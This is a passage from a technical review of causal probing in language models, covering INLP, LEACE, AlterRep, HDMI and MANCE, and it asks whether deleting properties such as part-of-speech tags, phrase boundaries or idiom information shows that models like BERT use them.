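The models translated between 76% and 82% of figurative idioms word for word, and paraphrased the rest. A program classified each translation by checking whether it contained a literal equivalent of one of the idiom's key words. Human annotators agreed with 75% to 88% of the program's paraphrase labels for figurative idioms, depending on the language.

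When a model paraphrased an idiom, the idiom's words attended more to each other and less to the rest of the sentence than when it translated a literal phrase word for word. The encoder seemed to treat the idiom more as a single unit. To test whether this affected the translation, Dankers and colleagues trained 50 INLP classifiers to separate idioms that a model would paraphrase from those it would translate literally. They deleted the directions the classifiers had learned from the idiom's vectors in the lower layers, then had the model retranslate the sentences whose idioms it had paraphrased.

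Many of the translations became literal. The Danish model had translated "across the board" with an equivalent Danish idiom, but after the deletion it wrote a phrase meaning roughly "across the board of directors". The Dutch model had translated "we don't see eye to eye" with an expression for disagreeing, but afterwards it produced something like "we see no eye against eye". The deletion also weakened the Dutch model's attention within idioms and strengthened its attention between idioms and their context, which made the attention patterns for idioms more like those for literal phrases.

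The table shows how often paraphrases became literal, averaged over idioms. For the comparison in the last column, the researchers deleted information about whether the idiom's words were more or less common than average.

| Target language | Idiom information deleted (%) | Word frequency deleted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 36 | 34 |
| German | 33 | 33 |
| Swedish | 27 | 27 |
| Danish | 32 | 27 |
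| French | 37 | 30 |
| Italian | 39 | 34 |
| Spanish | 40 | 30 |

Deleting word frequency worked almost as well, with an average difference of 4 points. Dankers and colleagues take this as a sign that idiomatic translations are brittle, and that a model falls back on translating word by word when it loses information. That seems right, but it also means that most of the effect isn't evidence that the models depend on idiom information in particular. The difference is largest in Spanish and French, so the case for a specific effect is stronger there.

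The labels are another problem, because the classifiers were trained only on figurative idioms and learned to predict what the model would do with them, not whether they were figurative. Deleting directions that predict a model's output is more likely to affect that output than deleting directions learned from a linguistic label.

As with phrase boundaries in BERT, the best layers for reading the information differed from the best layers for changing the model's behaviour. Probes identified figurative phrases most accurately at the top of the encoder, but deletions generally worked best in the lower layers and were much less effective when they included the sixth (last) layer.

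Newer language models also seem to settle the meaning of idioms early. In *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*, Oh, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.2 1B unfinished sentences such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so". The next word can fit the figurative meaning (such as "old") or the literal one (such as "angry"). They then replaced the output of one component at a time at the idiom's tokens, using that component's average output over all the test sentences.

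Replacing the attention output at layer 1 (counting from 0) lowered the total probability of 20 figurative continuations by 0.30 and raised that of 20 literal ones by 0.16. From layer 4 onwards, replacements had little or no effect. Early layers were also crucial in a larger Llama model and two Qwen models, and *Anatomy of an Idiom* (2025) reports that idioms take on their figurative meaning early in Gemma 2 2B. Replacing a component's output removes everything it contributes, so it is a cruder test than deleting one property. But general damage wouldn't easily explain why the literal continuations became more likely.

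### Why BERT's last layer shows so little

After BERT's last layer, tokens no longer exchange information, so a phrase boundary can help only by making some words more likely than others. It is a weak clue, because phrases can begin with many kinds of words: in the example sentence, "Maria", "lost", "the" and "in" all begin phrases but belong to four different word classes. A boundary can be more useful in earlier layers, where it can help determine which other words a token should draw on.

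An experiment with artificial languages supports this distinction. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained tiny transformers on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]), which resemble the brackets linguists draw around phrases. To close a bracket correctly, a model has to find the most recent one that is still open. Probes could recover how deeply nested each position was and how far apart two brackets were in the structure. Deleting the directions for depth, or a few of those for distance, barely changed accuracy.

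By contrast, blocking attention from a closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random link lowered it by 1 point. Further interventions suggested that the models do use depth and distance to direct attention. Sharma and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained the same kind of network on subject–verb agreement, where blocking the link from the verb to its subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs. These networks have only two layers, and each answer depends on finding one earlier token, which favours reliance on a single link. BERT may spread the computation over more tokens and layers.

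The choice of task also matters, because average word-prediction accuracy can hide a large effect on a few words. Suppose one token in 200 is a verb separated from its subject by a misleading noun, and losing the boundary lowers BERT's accuracy on those verbs by 14 percentage points. Its overall accuracy would fall by only 0.07 points, too little to notice in the original experiment. Kumon and Yanaka's test sentences all depended on attaching a phrase to the right noun, so the same kind of loss affected every one of them.

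Some tasks depend more directly on phrases. In *Active Use of Latent Constituency Representation* (2024), people and ChatGPT saw one example of a sentence with some words deleted, then had to delete words from a new sentence. Both removed complete phrases more often than expected by chance. A model can hardly do this without some information about where phrases begin and end, but the experiment didn't examine which internal representations ChatGPT used.

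The experiments also differ in the type of phrase information they target. A phrase-start label is the same for the first word of a short noun phrase and the first word of a long clause. AlterRep targets one kind of clause, whose boundary determines which noun a verb agrees with, and the idiom classifiers predict whether a phrase has a meaning of its own. Unsurprisingly, more specific information has clearer effects on the predictions it should influence.

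None of these experiments varies just one of the layer, the task and the type of information. AlterRep, for example, differs from the original deletion in all three, and also strengthens a signal instead of removing it. A more direct comparison would use LEACE to delete ordinary phrase starts and ends from BERT's middle layers, and measure both general word prediction and the choice between "is" and "are". If only the choice between "is" and "are" got worse, the task would explain most of the contrast. If general word prediction also got much worse than it does after deletion at the last layer, the layer would matter more.

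## Can removing a property show that a model uses it?

If removing a property hurts a model's predictions more than a random deletion does, the model relies on something in the deleted directions, but not necessarily on the property itself. The deletion may also have removed correlated information, or produced vectors so unusual that the model can't process them normally. A deletion with no effect doesn't rule out that the model uses the property, because the property may survive in a form that linear probes can't read. Most tests of these problems concern grammatical number or gender rather than parts of speech.

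### Correlated information

Kumar and colleagues tested whether a model can fail the amnesic test on a property it never used. They trained classifiers on examples that all had the same value of a property, so the classifiers had no reason to rely on it. One classifier decided whether one sentence contradicted another, and the property was the presence of negation words such as "nobody" or "never".

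They then used INLP to remove negation from the representations, keeping the classifier fixed. They fitted INLP on several datasets that differed in how strongly negation was correlated with contradiction. Whenever there was any correlation, the classifier's accuracy eventually fell to chance. In two similar tests on tweets, removing the author's gender or race reduced accuracy to below 60%. Under amnesic probing, these drops would count as evidence that the classifiers used negation, gender and race.

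Elazar and colleagues check more than the drop in accuracy, but their controls wouldn't reliably catch this mistake. INLP's directions partly encode information that the task needs, so deleting them lowers accuracy more than deleting random ones. Giving the property's labels back to the model can also hide the problem. If negation and contradiction agree in 90% of examples, a retrained classifier can get 90% right from the negation label alone.

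In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) object that such criticisms concern whether someone could retrain a model to use a removed property, not whether an existing model uses it. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't address the experiments in which Kumar and colleagues left the classifier unchanged.

LEACE has a milder version of the same problem. Suppose one coordinate encodes profession and another encodes gender, each as 1 or −1 with both values equally common, and the two agree for 90% of people. For someone whose profession is 1, removing gender with LEACE changes the profession coordinate to 0.2 if their gender is 1 and to 1.8 if it is −1. A classifier that uses only the sign of this coordinate still gets every profession right. But for 90% of people the coordinate shrinks to a fifth of its original size, so adding noise would cause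 more mistakes than before, even though the classifier never used gender. Parts of speech and dependency labels overlap heavily, so some of LEACE's effect on BERT could arise this way.

### What a linear deletion leaves behind

BERT may be able to use the nonlinear traces that LEACE and INLP leave in its last layer's vectors, even though it only multiplies those vectors by a matrix. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) proves a result that nearly rules this out for models that choose between two answers, under certain assumptions. But three possible answers are enough to get around this limit, and BERT chooses from 30,000 tokens.

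Suppose a representation is a single number h, which is 1 for half of the nouns, −1 for the other half and 0 for all verbs. Both classes have a mean of 0, so LEACE has nothing to remove. Suppose also that the model gives "keys" a score of h, "maps" a score of −h and "ran" a constant score of 0.5. "Keys" scores highest when h is 1, "maps" when h is −1 and "ran" when h is 0, so the model still predicts a noun for every noun and a verb for every verb.

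Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, measured how much nonlinear information survives removal in practice. They took representations from the middle layers of 13 language models, with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, and used LEACE or INLP to remove information about gender, safety or sycophancy. They then trained a small neural network to recover it. After LEACE, the network was on average 19.1 points more accurate than always giving the most common answer, and after INLP it was 15.2 points more accurate.

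Their own method, MANCE, trains a nonlinear probe and finds, for each vector, the direction in which a small change would most affect the probe's prediction. It then looks up the vector's nearest neighbours among unedited representations and keeps only the part of the change that follows directions in which those neighbours differ. It repeats this in small steps, retraining the probe every eight rounds. Adding MANCE after LEACE reduced the network's advantage from 19.1 to 1.5 points, and adding it after INLP reduced the advantage from 15.2 to 1.8. These averages cover edits that lowered accuracy on a second property, such as profession, by at most one point.

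The original study proposed switching to nonlinear removal once good methods existed, and MANCE is a candidate. But Avitan and colleagues tested no grammatical property, and they evaluated the edits with probes rather than by the models' predictions. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, warn that more powerful interventions may also do more damage to other information. This could be hard to avoid for parts of speech, because a nonlinear probe that can identify the word a vector stands for can usually predict its tag too. Removing every trace of the tag might therefore mean removing the word.

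### Vectors that no sentence produces

Deleting a property can also produce a vector unlike any the model computes from real text. The model may then make mistakes because the vector is unusual, not because the property is missing.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this happens. If the natural representations of a class fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1), both on the circle, gives (1, 1), which lies outside it. They found that three common kinds of intervention pushed representations away from their natural distribution in real models. They did not test INLP or LEACE.

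Such a shift is harmless if it doesn't affect the rest of the network. Grant and colleagues call it "pernicious" if it activates parts of the network that are inactive on ordinary text, because an intervention can then produce the expected answer through a mechanism the model does not normally use.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by adding hidden units to four language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The units were inactive on every test sentence but could activate when an intervention pushed the model outside its normal range. Switching the units off showed which successful interventions had depended on them. Distance from natural representations was a poor way to identify these interventions. On a task with "he" and "she", they tended to be closer to natural representations than the other successful ones. Staying near natural representations,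 as MANCE does, therefore does not guarantee a sound result.

Liu and Chen also examined the original models, without added units. They restricted later neurons to the range of values they take in ordinary runs with the same answer, then checked whether the intervention still worked. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on out-of-range activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did for verb agreement in one set-up, where Liu and Chen had barred the search from the directions that normally carry the information. The check can miss cases where each neuron stays within its usual range but the combination is unnatural.

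These interventions changed a property's value instead of deleting the property, so the low rates may not apply to amnesic probing. The main risk also differs with deletion, because an unnatural vector is then more likely to cause a wrong answer than a right one. This probably happened in the scrubbed Pythia models that predicted text worse than token frequencies alone.

### Measuring completeness and selectivity

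Canby and colleagues proposed a way to score interventions and tried it on verb agreement in BERT. In "The boy with the keys ___ the door", the verb has to agree with "boy". An intervention on the masked verb's vector should change the encoded number of the subject without changing that of "keys".

They used validation probes to predict the grammatical number of the subject and the other noun. They trained these probes on unedited vectors from sentences they had not used to build the interventions. The two nouns' numbers were independent in this training data, so a probe for one noun could not improve its accuracy by using the other noun's number. At the last layer, the probes were 99.4% accurate for the subject and 88.4% for the other noun.

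Completeness measures how fully the intervention changes its target. If the intervention is meant to switch the subject from singular to plural, completeness is the probability p that the probe then gives to "plural". If it is meant to delete number, the probe should give both values a probability of 50%, and completeness is:

C = 1 − 2|p − 0.5|

Selectivity measures how little the intervention affects the other noun. If the probe's probability that this noun is plural is q before the intervention and q′ afterwards, selectivity is:

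S = 1 − |q′ − q| / max(q, 1 − q)

Both scores are averaged over the test sentences, and their harmonic mean is called reliability:

R = 2CS / (C + S)

For example, if p is 0.9 after a deletion, completeness is 0.2. If q falls from 0.8 to 0.6, selectivity is 0.75. Reliability is then 0.32, much closer to the lower score. An intervention that does nothing therefore has low reliability, even though its selectivity is perfect.

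The table shows the last-layer results, with each method at its most reliable setting. RLACE, a deletion method, searches for the subspace whose removal best prevents a linear classifier from detecting the property. AlterRep reverses the signal along INLP's directions. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack change the vector until a nonlinear probe predicts the opposite grammatical number.

| Method | Intervention | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
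|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Deletes number | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Deletes number | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Reverses number | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Reverses number | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| PGD | Reverses number | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| AutoAttack | Reverses number | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |

The two deletion methods are the least reliable because their completeness is low. A completeness of 0.33 means that the probe still gave one of the two numbers a probability of about 83% on average. Deletion also came last at nearly every earlier layer. The three nonlinear methods were the most reliable at layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable from layer 10 on.

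Canby and colleagues did not test LEACE, so these scores have little bearing on the best current evidence on parts of speech. The selectivity scores also cover only one other property, so an intervention could destroy information about tense or word meaning and still score well.

### Is deletion itself the problem?

AlterRep and INLP used the same classifiers in this experiment, so the choice of directions can't explain the gap between them. Canby and colleagues think the problem is the idea of deletion. Switching the number of "boy" corresponds to changing the word to "boys", but every English noun has grammatical number, so no sentence corresponds to the version with number deleted.

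They also consider that the validation probes never saw vectors without grammatical number during training, and may answer confidently because such vectors are unfamiliar. If a probe assigned 83% probability to "singular" for every edited vector, completeness would be 0.33 even though its answers would reveal nothing about the original subject's number.

The scoring rule makes this worse. About 70% of the subjects in the test sentences were singular. If a probe gave every edited vector a 70% chance of being singular, it would be using no information from the vector, but the deletion would still score only 0.60 for completeness. The low scores therefore don't prove that INLP and RLACE left the subject's number readable. Retraining a probe on the edited vectors, as Elazar and colleagues did, tests that better.

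Still, the fixed probes resemble BERT in that neither is retrained on the edited vectors. If an unfamiliar vector leads a probe to a confident but meaningless answer, it could do the same to BERT. So although retrained probes test whether the information is gone, fixed probes give some idea of how a model that hasn't been trained on the edited vectors responds to its absence.

Some natural sentences may also produce vectors similar to those left by a deletion. In "The sheep ___ in the field", the subject could be singular or plural, so BERT's vector for the missing verb may not clearly encode either. Comparing such vectors with ones from which number has been deleted would help to separate the two explanations. The part of speech of a masked word is often uncertain too, so deleting part-of-speech information may produce less unusual vectors when the word is masked than when it is visible.

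### Intervening without a probe

In *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026) avoid having to choose a probe by using the model's own output. Their counterfactual method, HDMI, changes a vector in the direction that most increases the score of one word relative to another, such as "are" relative to "is".

At the last layer, this direction is the difference between the two words' rows in the output matrix. In the earlier two-word example, "keys" had the row (1, 1) and "ran" had (1, 0), so the direction from "keys" to "ran" is (0, −1). Moving two steps along it changes the vector (2, 1) to (2, −1). "Ran" then scores 2 and "keys" scores 1, so the model predicts "ran".

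They scored the method with the same measures and the same collection of agreement sentences as Canby and colleagues, but on two next-word models.

| Model | Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | HDMI | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | AlterRep | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Pythia-70M | HDMI | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-70M | AlterRep | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.49 |

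HDMI disturbs the other noun's number less than AlterRep does, especially in Pythia. But on one set of sentences from a wider grammatical benchmark, HDMI's reliability in LLaMA was 0.63, compared with 0.96 for FGSM.

These scores are evidence that the edit is precise, but not that the models depend on grammatical number. HDMI edits in a direction chosen to change the verb, so at the last layer a large enough edit will always change the prediction. The scores come from probes, and show that pushing a model from "is" to "are" also changes the grammatical number a probe detects. Khorasani and colleagues did not compare HDMI with any deletion method, so their results don't show whether deletion is as unreliable in these models as it seemed to be in BERT.

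### What a null result shows

A deletion that leaves predictions unchanged is informative only if it really removed the property. A new probe, preferably a nonlinear one, should fail to detect the property in the edited vectors. The task must also be sensitive enough to reveal a loss. Average word-prediction performance may not reveal one if the property matters for only a few words.

If both conditions hold, the model doesn't need the property at that layer for that task, but it may still use the property when it is available. For example, a model could use both the part of speech and the dependency label, yet perform well enough with either one alone. The results for phrase boundaries therefore show only that BERT can largely do without the boundary information that linear probes find in its last layer.

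### What a positive result shows

When a targeted deletion does more harm than a random one of similar size, the model probably relies on something that varies with the property. Elazar and colleagues say they removed only an approximation of the property, and they urge caution about causal conclusions. Davies and Khakzar add that if removing either of two properties has the same effect, the experiment can't show which one the model was using.

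Researchers can strengthen a positive result by trying the same deletion on a model that can't have learned to use the property. Kumar and colleagues recommend this as a basic check on any removal method. The inference models that Ravichander and colleagues trained only on past-tense sentences would be suitable for testing the deletion of tense. If it lowered these models' accuracy, a similar drop in another model would be weak evidence that the other model used tense.

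Another way is to predict a specific error. If a model uses the subject's number, deleting that information should make the model do worse, but general damage could do the same. Reversing the number should make the model choose "are" instead of "is", without affecting sentences where number makes no difference. General damage is much less likely to produce that pattern, although a reversal can still change correlated information.

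The LEACE results for BERT meet the basic standard for a positive result but not these stricter ones. They support the claim that BERT's word predictions rely on information closely tied to fine part-of-speech tags, but they can't separate the effect of the tags from that of correlated properties, such as grammatical relations and word frequency.

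## Why do some kinds of information matter more than others?

No single explanation fits all the results. In the 2021 experiment, the number of deleted directions explains most of the damage from removing dependency labels. It doesn't explain the order Dobrzeniecka and colleagues found with LEACE in 2025, where removing fine tags had the largest effect, followed by dependency labels and then coarse tags. That order fits better with how much information each label gives about the word itself. The differences in effect between properties also depend on the choice of layer, and overlap between properties makes every comparison less certain. How easily a property can be detected with a probe is a poor predictor of how much BERT depends on it.

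### The number of deleted directions

In the 2021 experiment, the more directions it took to remove a property, the more accuracy BERT lost. With the word visible, the six properties rank in the same order by directions removed and by accuracy lost, from dependency labels (738 directions, 87 points lost) down to phrase ends (22 directions, a slight gain). The two rankings also match exactly with the word hidden, when removing phrase ends took more directions and did more damage than removing phrase starts. Elazar and colleagues don't report this comparison, but it follows from their tables. Two unrelated rankings of six properties would match exactly one time in 720.

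A property with many classes takes more directions to remove, but it may also give BERT more information about the word, so the match doesn't prove that the number of directions caused the damage. The random-direction controls help separate these explanations. With the word visible, deleting the same number of random directions did 94% as much damage as removing dependency labels, 46% as much as removing fine tags, and only 13% to 14% as much as removing coarse tags or named entities. The number of directions can therefore explain most of the dependency result and perhaps half of the fine-tag result, but little of the other two.

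Subtracting the random damage lowers the rank correlation between the number of directions and the effect from 1 to 0.64 when the word is visible, and to 0.09 when it is hidden.

In the 2025 re-run, LEACE deleted 45 directions for fine tags, 41 for dependency labels and 12 for coarse tags, and the effects again ranked in the same order. This time the number of directions is a poor explanation for that order, because deleting as many random directions lowered the score by less than half a point. Fine tags also had only four more directions than dependency labels, which can't explain why their effect was 3.3 times as large with the word visible and 2.3 times as large with it hidden.

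### How much a label can reveal about the word

A label is more useful for predicting a word if it rules out more alternatives. Entropy, measured in bits, gives an upper limit on how useful it can be. It is the average uncertainty about a label before seeing it, so a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. If H stands for entropy, then:

H(word) − H(word | label) ≤ H(label)

The left side is how much learning a word's label reduces uncertainty about the word, on average. A label with one bit of entropy can at most double the typical probability of the right word, and a label with three bits can multiply it by at most eight.

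Elazar and colleagues give the number of classes K for each property and the share p of the most common class, but not the shares of the others. That is enough to calculate limits on the entropy. It is highest when all the other classes are equally common:

H ≤ −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) + (1 − p) log₂(K − 1)

For named entities, p is 0.8609 and K is 19, which gives an upper limit of 0.58 + 0.58 = 1.16 bits. The entropy is lowest when the remaining tokens fall into as few classes as possible, with none larger than the most common class. The table gives both limits, newly calculated from the published figures.

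| Property | Lowest possible entropy (bits) | Highest possible entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| Fine part-of-speech tag | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Coarse part-of-speech tag | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Named-entity label | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Phrase start | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Phrase end | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The true values are probably nearer the upper limits. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* measured entropy in another English treebank and found 3.61 of a possible 4 bits for 16 part-of-speech tags, and 4.48 of a possible 5.58 bits for 48 dependency labels.

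Some of the results match differences in entropy. Fine tags and dependency labels have higher upper limits on entropy than coarse tags, and removing them with LEACE did more damage. But the effects of removing fine tags and dependency labels differ by a factor of two or three, even though their upper limits are almost the same. Named entities and phrase boundaries are also close in entropy, but in 2021, with the word hidden, removing named entities had an excess effect of 8.5 points, compared with about one point or less for phrase boundaries.

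### Labels that describe the word and labels that describe its role

Much of the entropy of dependency labels may have little to do with which word is being labeled, which would help explain the difference between fine tags and dependency labels. "Lisbon" is a singular proper noun in almost any sentence, but it can be a subject, an object or the object of a preposition. Learning that a word is the subject therefore tells you less about which word it is than the entropy of dependency labels suggests.

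The measurements in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* allow a rough estimate of how much information a part-of-speech tag gives about a word. The paper's best probe that saw only the word, without its context, reduced the uncertainty about the tag from 3.61 bits to 0.39, so the word gives about 3.2 bits of information about the tag. Because mutual information is symmetric, the tag also gives about 3.2 bits about the word.

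For dependency labels, the probe was given both the word and the word it depends on, and it reduced the uncertainty about the label from 4.48 bits to 1.00. The label therefore carries about 3.5 bits of information about the two words together, and some of that is about the other word. Dependency labels have 0.87 bits more entropy than these part-of-speech tags, but they may carry no more information about the word itself.

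Fine tags add distinctions such as singular or plural and past or present, which usually show in the form of the word, so they should help more than coarse tags and probably more than dependency labels. The LEACE results follow the same order. The argument is only approximate, because the estimates come from a different treebank, with 16 tags instead of 12 or 45, and depend on how well the probes learned.

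*Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) found a similar contrast with simpler classifiers. Given fixed word vectors that ignore context, the classifiers got 63% of part-of-speech tags right but only 42% of dependency labels.

### Damage beyond the label

The gap between named entities and phrase boundaries may have a similar cause. A phrase boundary is probably a weak clue to the word, though nobody seems to have measured how weak. But part of the gap comes from the deletion method, because INLP did more damage than losing the entity label alone could do.

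Readers can check this using the published Kullback–Leibler divergences. If BERT's original probabilities are accurate, the average divergence equals the amount of information about the hidden word that BERT loses through the deletion. Multiplying the divergence by 1.44 converts it from natural logarithms to bits.

Removing named-entity information with the word hidden produced a divergence of 1.39, or 2.0 bits. A perfect predictor that lost only the entity label would lose at most 1.2 bits, so at least two-fifths of the divergence came from something else. For coarse tags, the divergence was 4.8 bits, but losing the label can explain at most 3.3. Either INLP deleted other useful information, or BERT made overconfident mistakes because it had never learned to use vectors without these labels. Deleting the same number of random directions produced a divergence of only 0.1 bits for named entities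 and 0.6 for coarse tags, so the number of directions deleted explains little of the excess.

The losses with LEACE stay within the limits. With the word hidden, BERT lost 2.0 bits when Dobrzeniecka and colleagues removed fine tags, 1.1 for dependency labels and 0.7 for coarse tags. Removing these labels could therefore account for each loss in full, though LEACE may also have removed other information. The losses for phrase boundaries were also well below their one-bit limit, even with INLP, at 0.1 bits for starts and 0.2 for ends.

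### Use at another layer

A property may seem unimportant because the experiment deleted it at the wrong layer. With the word visible, for example, deleting coarse tags at the last layer had an excess effect of 27.7 points, almost three times the 9.4 points for named entities. One layer earlier, at layer 11, the effects were 41.0 and 31.1 points, so the effect for coarse tags was only 1.3 times as large. These ratios are approximate, like all the layer comparisons that use INLP.

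The choice of layer probably also contributes to the weak result for phrase boundaries, but even in BERT's middle layers, removing information about phrase starts caused only a small loss.

Deleting a property at the right layer may still not change the final prediction. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains why with a standard example from philosophy. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking, and the ducking caused the survival, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, a property can affect an intermediate step in a model, and that step can affect the output, without the output depending on the property.

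Mueller shows that keeping only the features that affect a model's final prediction can hide part of its computation. Earlier work had used this method to find the features that help Pythia-70m continue a numbered list. One of them, in layer 3, promoted the next item in a sequence, but the search hadn't found anything that fed into it. Mueller repeated the search, measuring effects on that feature instead of on the prediction, and found features earlier in the model that detected individual numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences.

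Phrase boundaries could play a similar part in BERT by helping to group words, while seldom changing which word the model ranks first. Researchers who deleted phrase boundaries from a middle layer would detect this only if they measured changes in later representations as well as in word prediction.

### Overlap between properties

BERT may also do without one property, such as a part-of-speech tag, because another, such as a dependency label, gives it the same information. Mueller calls this overdetermination and argues that removing one cause at a time will systematically miss causes that have a substitute.

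Tucker and colleagues found that standard BERT, like their question-answering version, duplicates information about sentence structure, and that this duplication affected their interventions. In "The man saw the girl and the dog ___ tall", the choice between "was" and "were" depends on whether "the girl and the dog" is one phrase. Edits based on ordinary probes for depth had little or no effect on BERT's choice, while edits based on dropout probes had much larger effects.

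Duplicates of this kind can't easily explain a small effect with LEACE, which removes every copy that a linear probe can read. A substitute would have to be nonlinear, or be a different kind of information from which a linear probe can't recover the deleted label. The word itself is a likely substitute when it is visible to BERT, and the LEACE results are consistent with this. Hiding the word multiplies the share of accuracy lost by 2.8 for coarse tags, 2.0 for dependency labels and 1.4 for fine tags, so the visible word seems to compensate most for the loss of coarse tags. But the order of the three properties is the same whether or not the word is visible, so this compensation doesn't explain the order.

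Overlap can also make an effect look larger, because deleting one property removes part of another. *Subspace Chronicles* (2023) measured the overlap by training linear probes on several versions of BERT and comparing the directions they used. The probes for part of speech and dependency labels used very similar parts of the representation. The named-entity probes also overlapped with the part-of-speech probes, but less with the dependency probes. The overlap was strongest in the earlier part of BERT's training and weakened towards the end.

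Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023), in *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, showed that removing one category from a model's vectors can make it harder for a probe to identify another. They calculated the average vector for auxiliary verbs, such as "has" in "has done", in the BERT-like model RoBERTa. When they subtracted it from the vectors of ordinary verbs, the probe's accuracy on those verbs fell by 53%. Subtracting the average ordinary verb from auxiliaries lowered accuracy by only 11%, and subtracting random vectors made little difference. They measured probe accuracy, so the same subtraction might affect word prediction differently. They also found overlap between parts of speech and related dependency labels.

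Much of the apparent effect of dependency labels could therefore come from part-of-speech information that LEACE removes along with them. With the word hidden, the excess effects were 8.3 points for dependency labels and 6.3 for coarse tags. Deleting both together would help show how they are related. If the combined effect were about 8 points, the two deletions would mostly be removing the same useful information. If it were close to 15 points, their effects would be largely separate. A much larger effect would suggest that the model had been using each kind of information to make up for the loss of the other.

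### Ease of extraction

Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between a probe's accuracy in extracting a property and the model's accuracy after that property was deleted. This seems to contradict the seemingly reasonable expectation that a model would make the information it needs easy to extract. However, with only six properties, the result depends heavily on how one measures the two accuracies.

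The table lists this comparison and four others, all calculated from the same published figures. Gain over guessing is a probe's accuracy minus the share of examples in the most common class. A positive correlation means that removing a property tends to do more damage when the property is easier to read.

| Measure of the probe | Measure of the damage | Correlation, word visible | Correlation, word hidden |
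|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Total drop | −0.09 | −0.71 |
| Accuracy | Excess effect | 0.58 | 0.26 |
| Gain over guessing | Total drop | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Gain over guessing | Excess effect | 0.52 | 0.09 |

The correlations range from strongly negative to strongly positive, and none is statistically significant, so they don't settle the question. The LEACE results cover only three properties, but they don't support a positive relationship with probe accuracy. Probes predicted coarse tags most accurately, but removing them had the smallest effect.

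In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) asked whether models are better at grammar when probes can read syntax from them more easily. They trained three kinds of probe on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters to find which words in a sentence depend on which. They then tested the models on BLiMP, which has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. Each pair contrasts an acceptable sentence with an unacceptable one, such as "The maps are old" and "The maps is old". A model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability.

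Differences in probe scores explained at most about 5% of the variation in the models' overall BLiMP scores, and none of the three probes had a statistically significant relationship with those scores. Among the 13 grammatical phenomena in BLiMP, only the agreement of words such as "herself" with the noun they refer to gave a significant result, and it did so for two of the three probes.

Agarwal and colleagues doubt even that result, because the scores of a control probe unrelated to syntax also correlated with how well the models handled one of the phenomena, irregular word forms. They had trained this probe to recover the distance between two words in GloVe, an older set of fixed word vectors.

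For individual sentences from four difficult test sets, they also checked whether the probe found the link that seemed most relevant, such as the one between a verb and its subject, and whether the model preferred the acceptable sentence. In three of the four sets, the two results disagreed in roughly 40% to 60% of cases for most models, about as often as two coin tosses do.

Agarwal and colleagues compared models rather than properties and didn't delete anything. Their results therefore show only that a probe's success is a poor predictor of a model's grammatical ability, not that the models ignore syntax. A real relationship would also be hard to detect if the models' BLiMP scores were too similar.

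One reason for the mismatch is that a probe and a model can rely on different features. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. Most of the features most aligned with the probe were not among those the model used most, and the rank correlation between alignment with the probe and use by the model was only 0.10. Deleting features that both relied on changed up to 27% of the model's outputs, compared with 6% for features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random features. Truthfulness isn't a grammatical property, but the same mismatch could arise with any probe.

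Probe accuracy also doesn't show how much of a representation a property accounts for. Shen and colleagues measured this with an encoding probe, which reverses an ordinary probe by reconstructing the model's vector from a list of linguistic features. They then left out one group of features and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Because the error is always measured on the same vectors, the effects of different groups can be compared directly.

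BERT's representations were reconstructed from two groups of features. The syntactic group included part of speech, dependency label and position in the sentence, and the lexical group consisted of fixed word vectors. Leaving out either group made the reconstruction worse, so BERT's representations encode syntax beyond what these word vectors can explain. At every layer, leaving out the lexical features worsened the reconstruction more than leaving out the syntactic ones.

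The method also shows that a successful probe can be misleading. In a speech model trained to identify speakers, ordinary probes could detect which sound was being spoken from the top layers, but features describing the sounds contributed almost nothing to reconstructing those layers. Phrase boundaries in BERT's last layer might be similar, since they are easy to detect and removing them hardly changes its predictions, but Shen and colleagues didn't include them.

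An encoding probe can't show what a model uses, because it doesn't change the model. Its comparisons between groups of features also depend on the size of each group. In one speech model, reducing the word vectors from 100 numbers to 25 cut their measured contribution to 57% of its original value. The syntactic group combines part of speech with dependency labels, so the results can't show which of the two accounts for more of BERT's representations. Testing them as separate groups and then deleting each with LEACE would show whether BERT depends more on the property that accounts for more of its representations.
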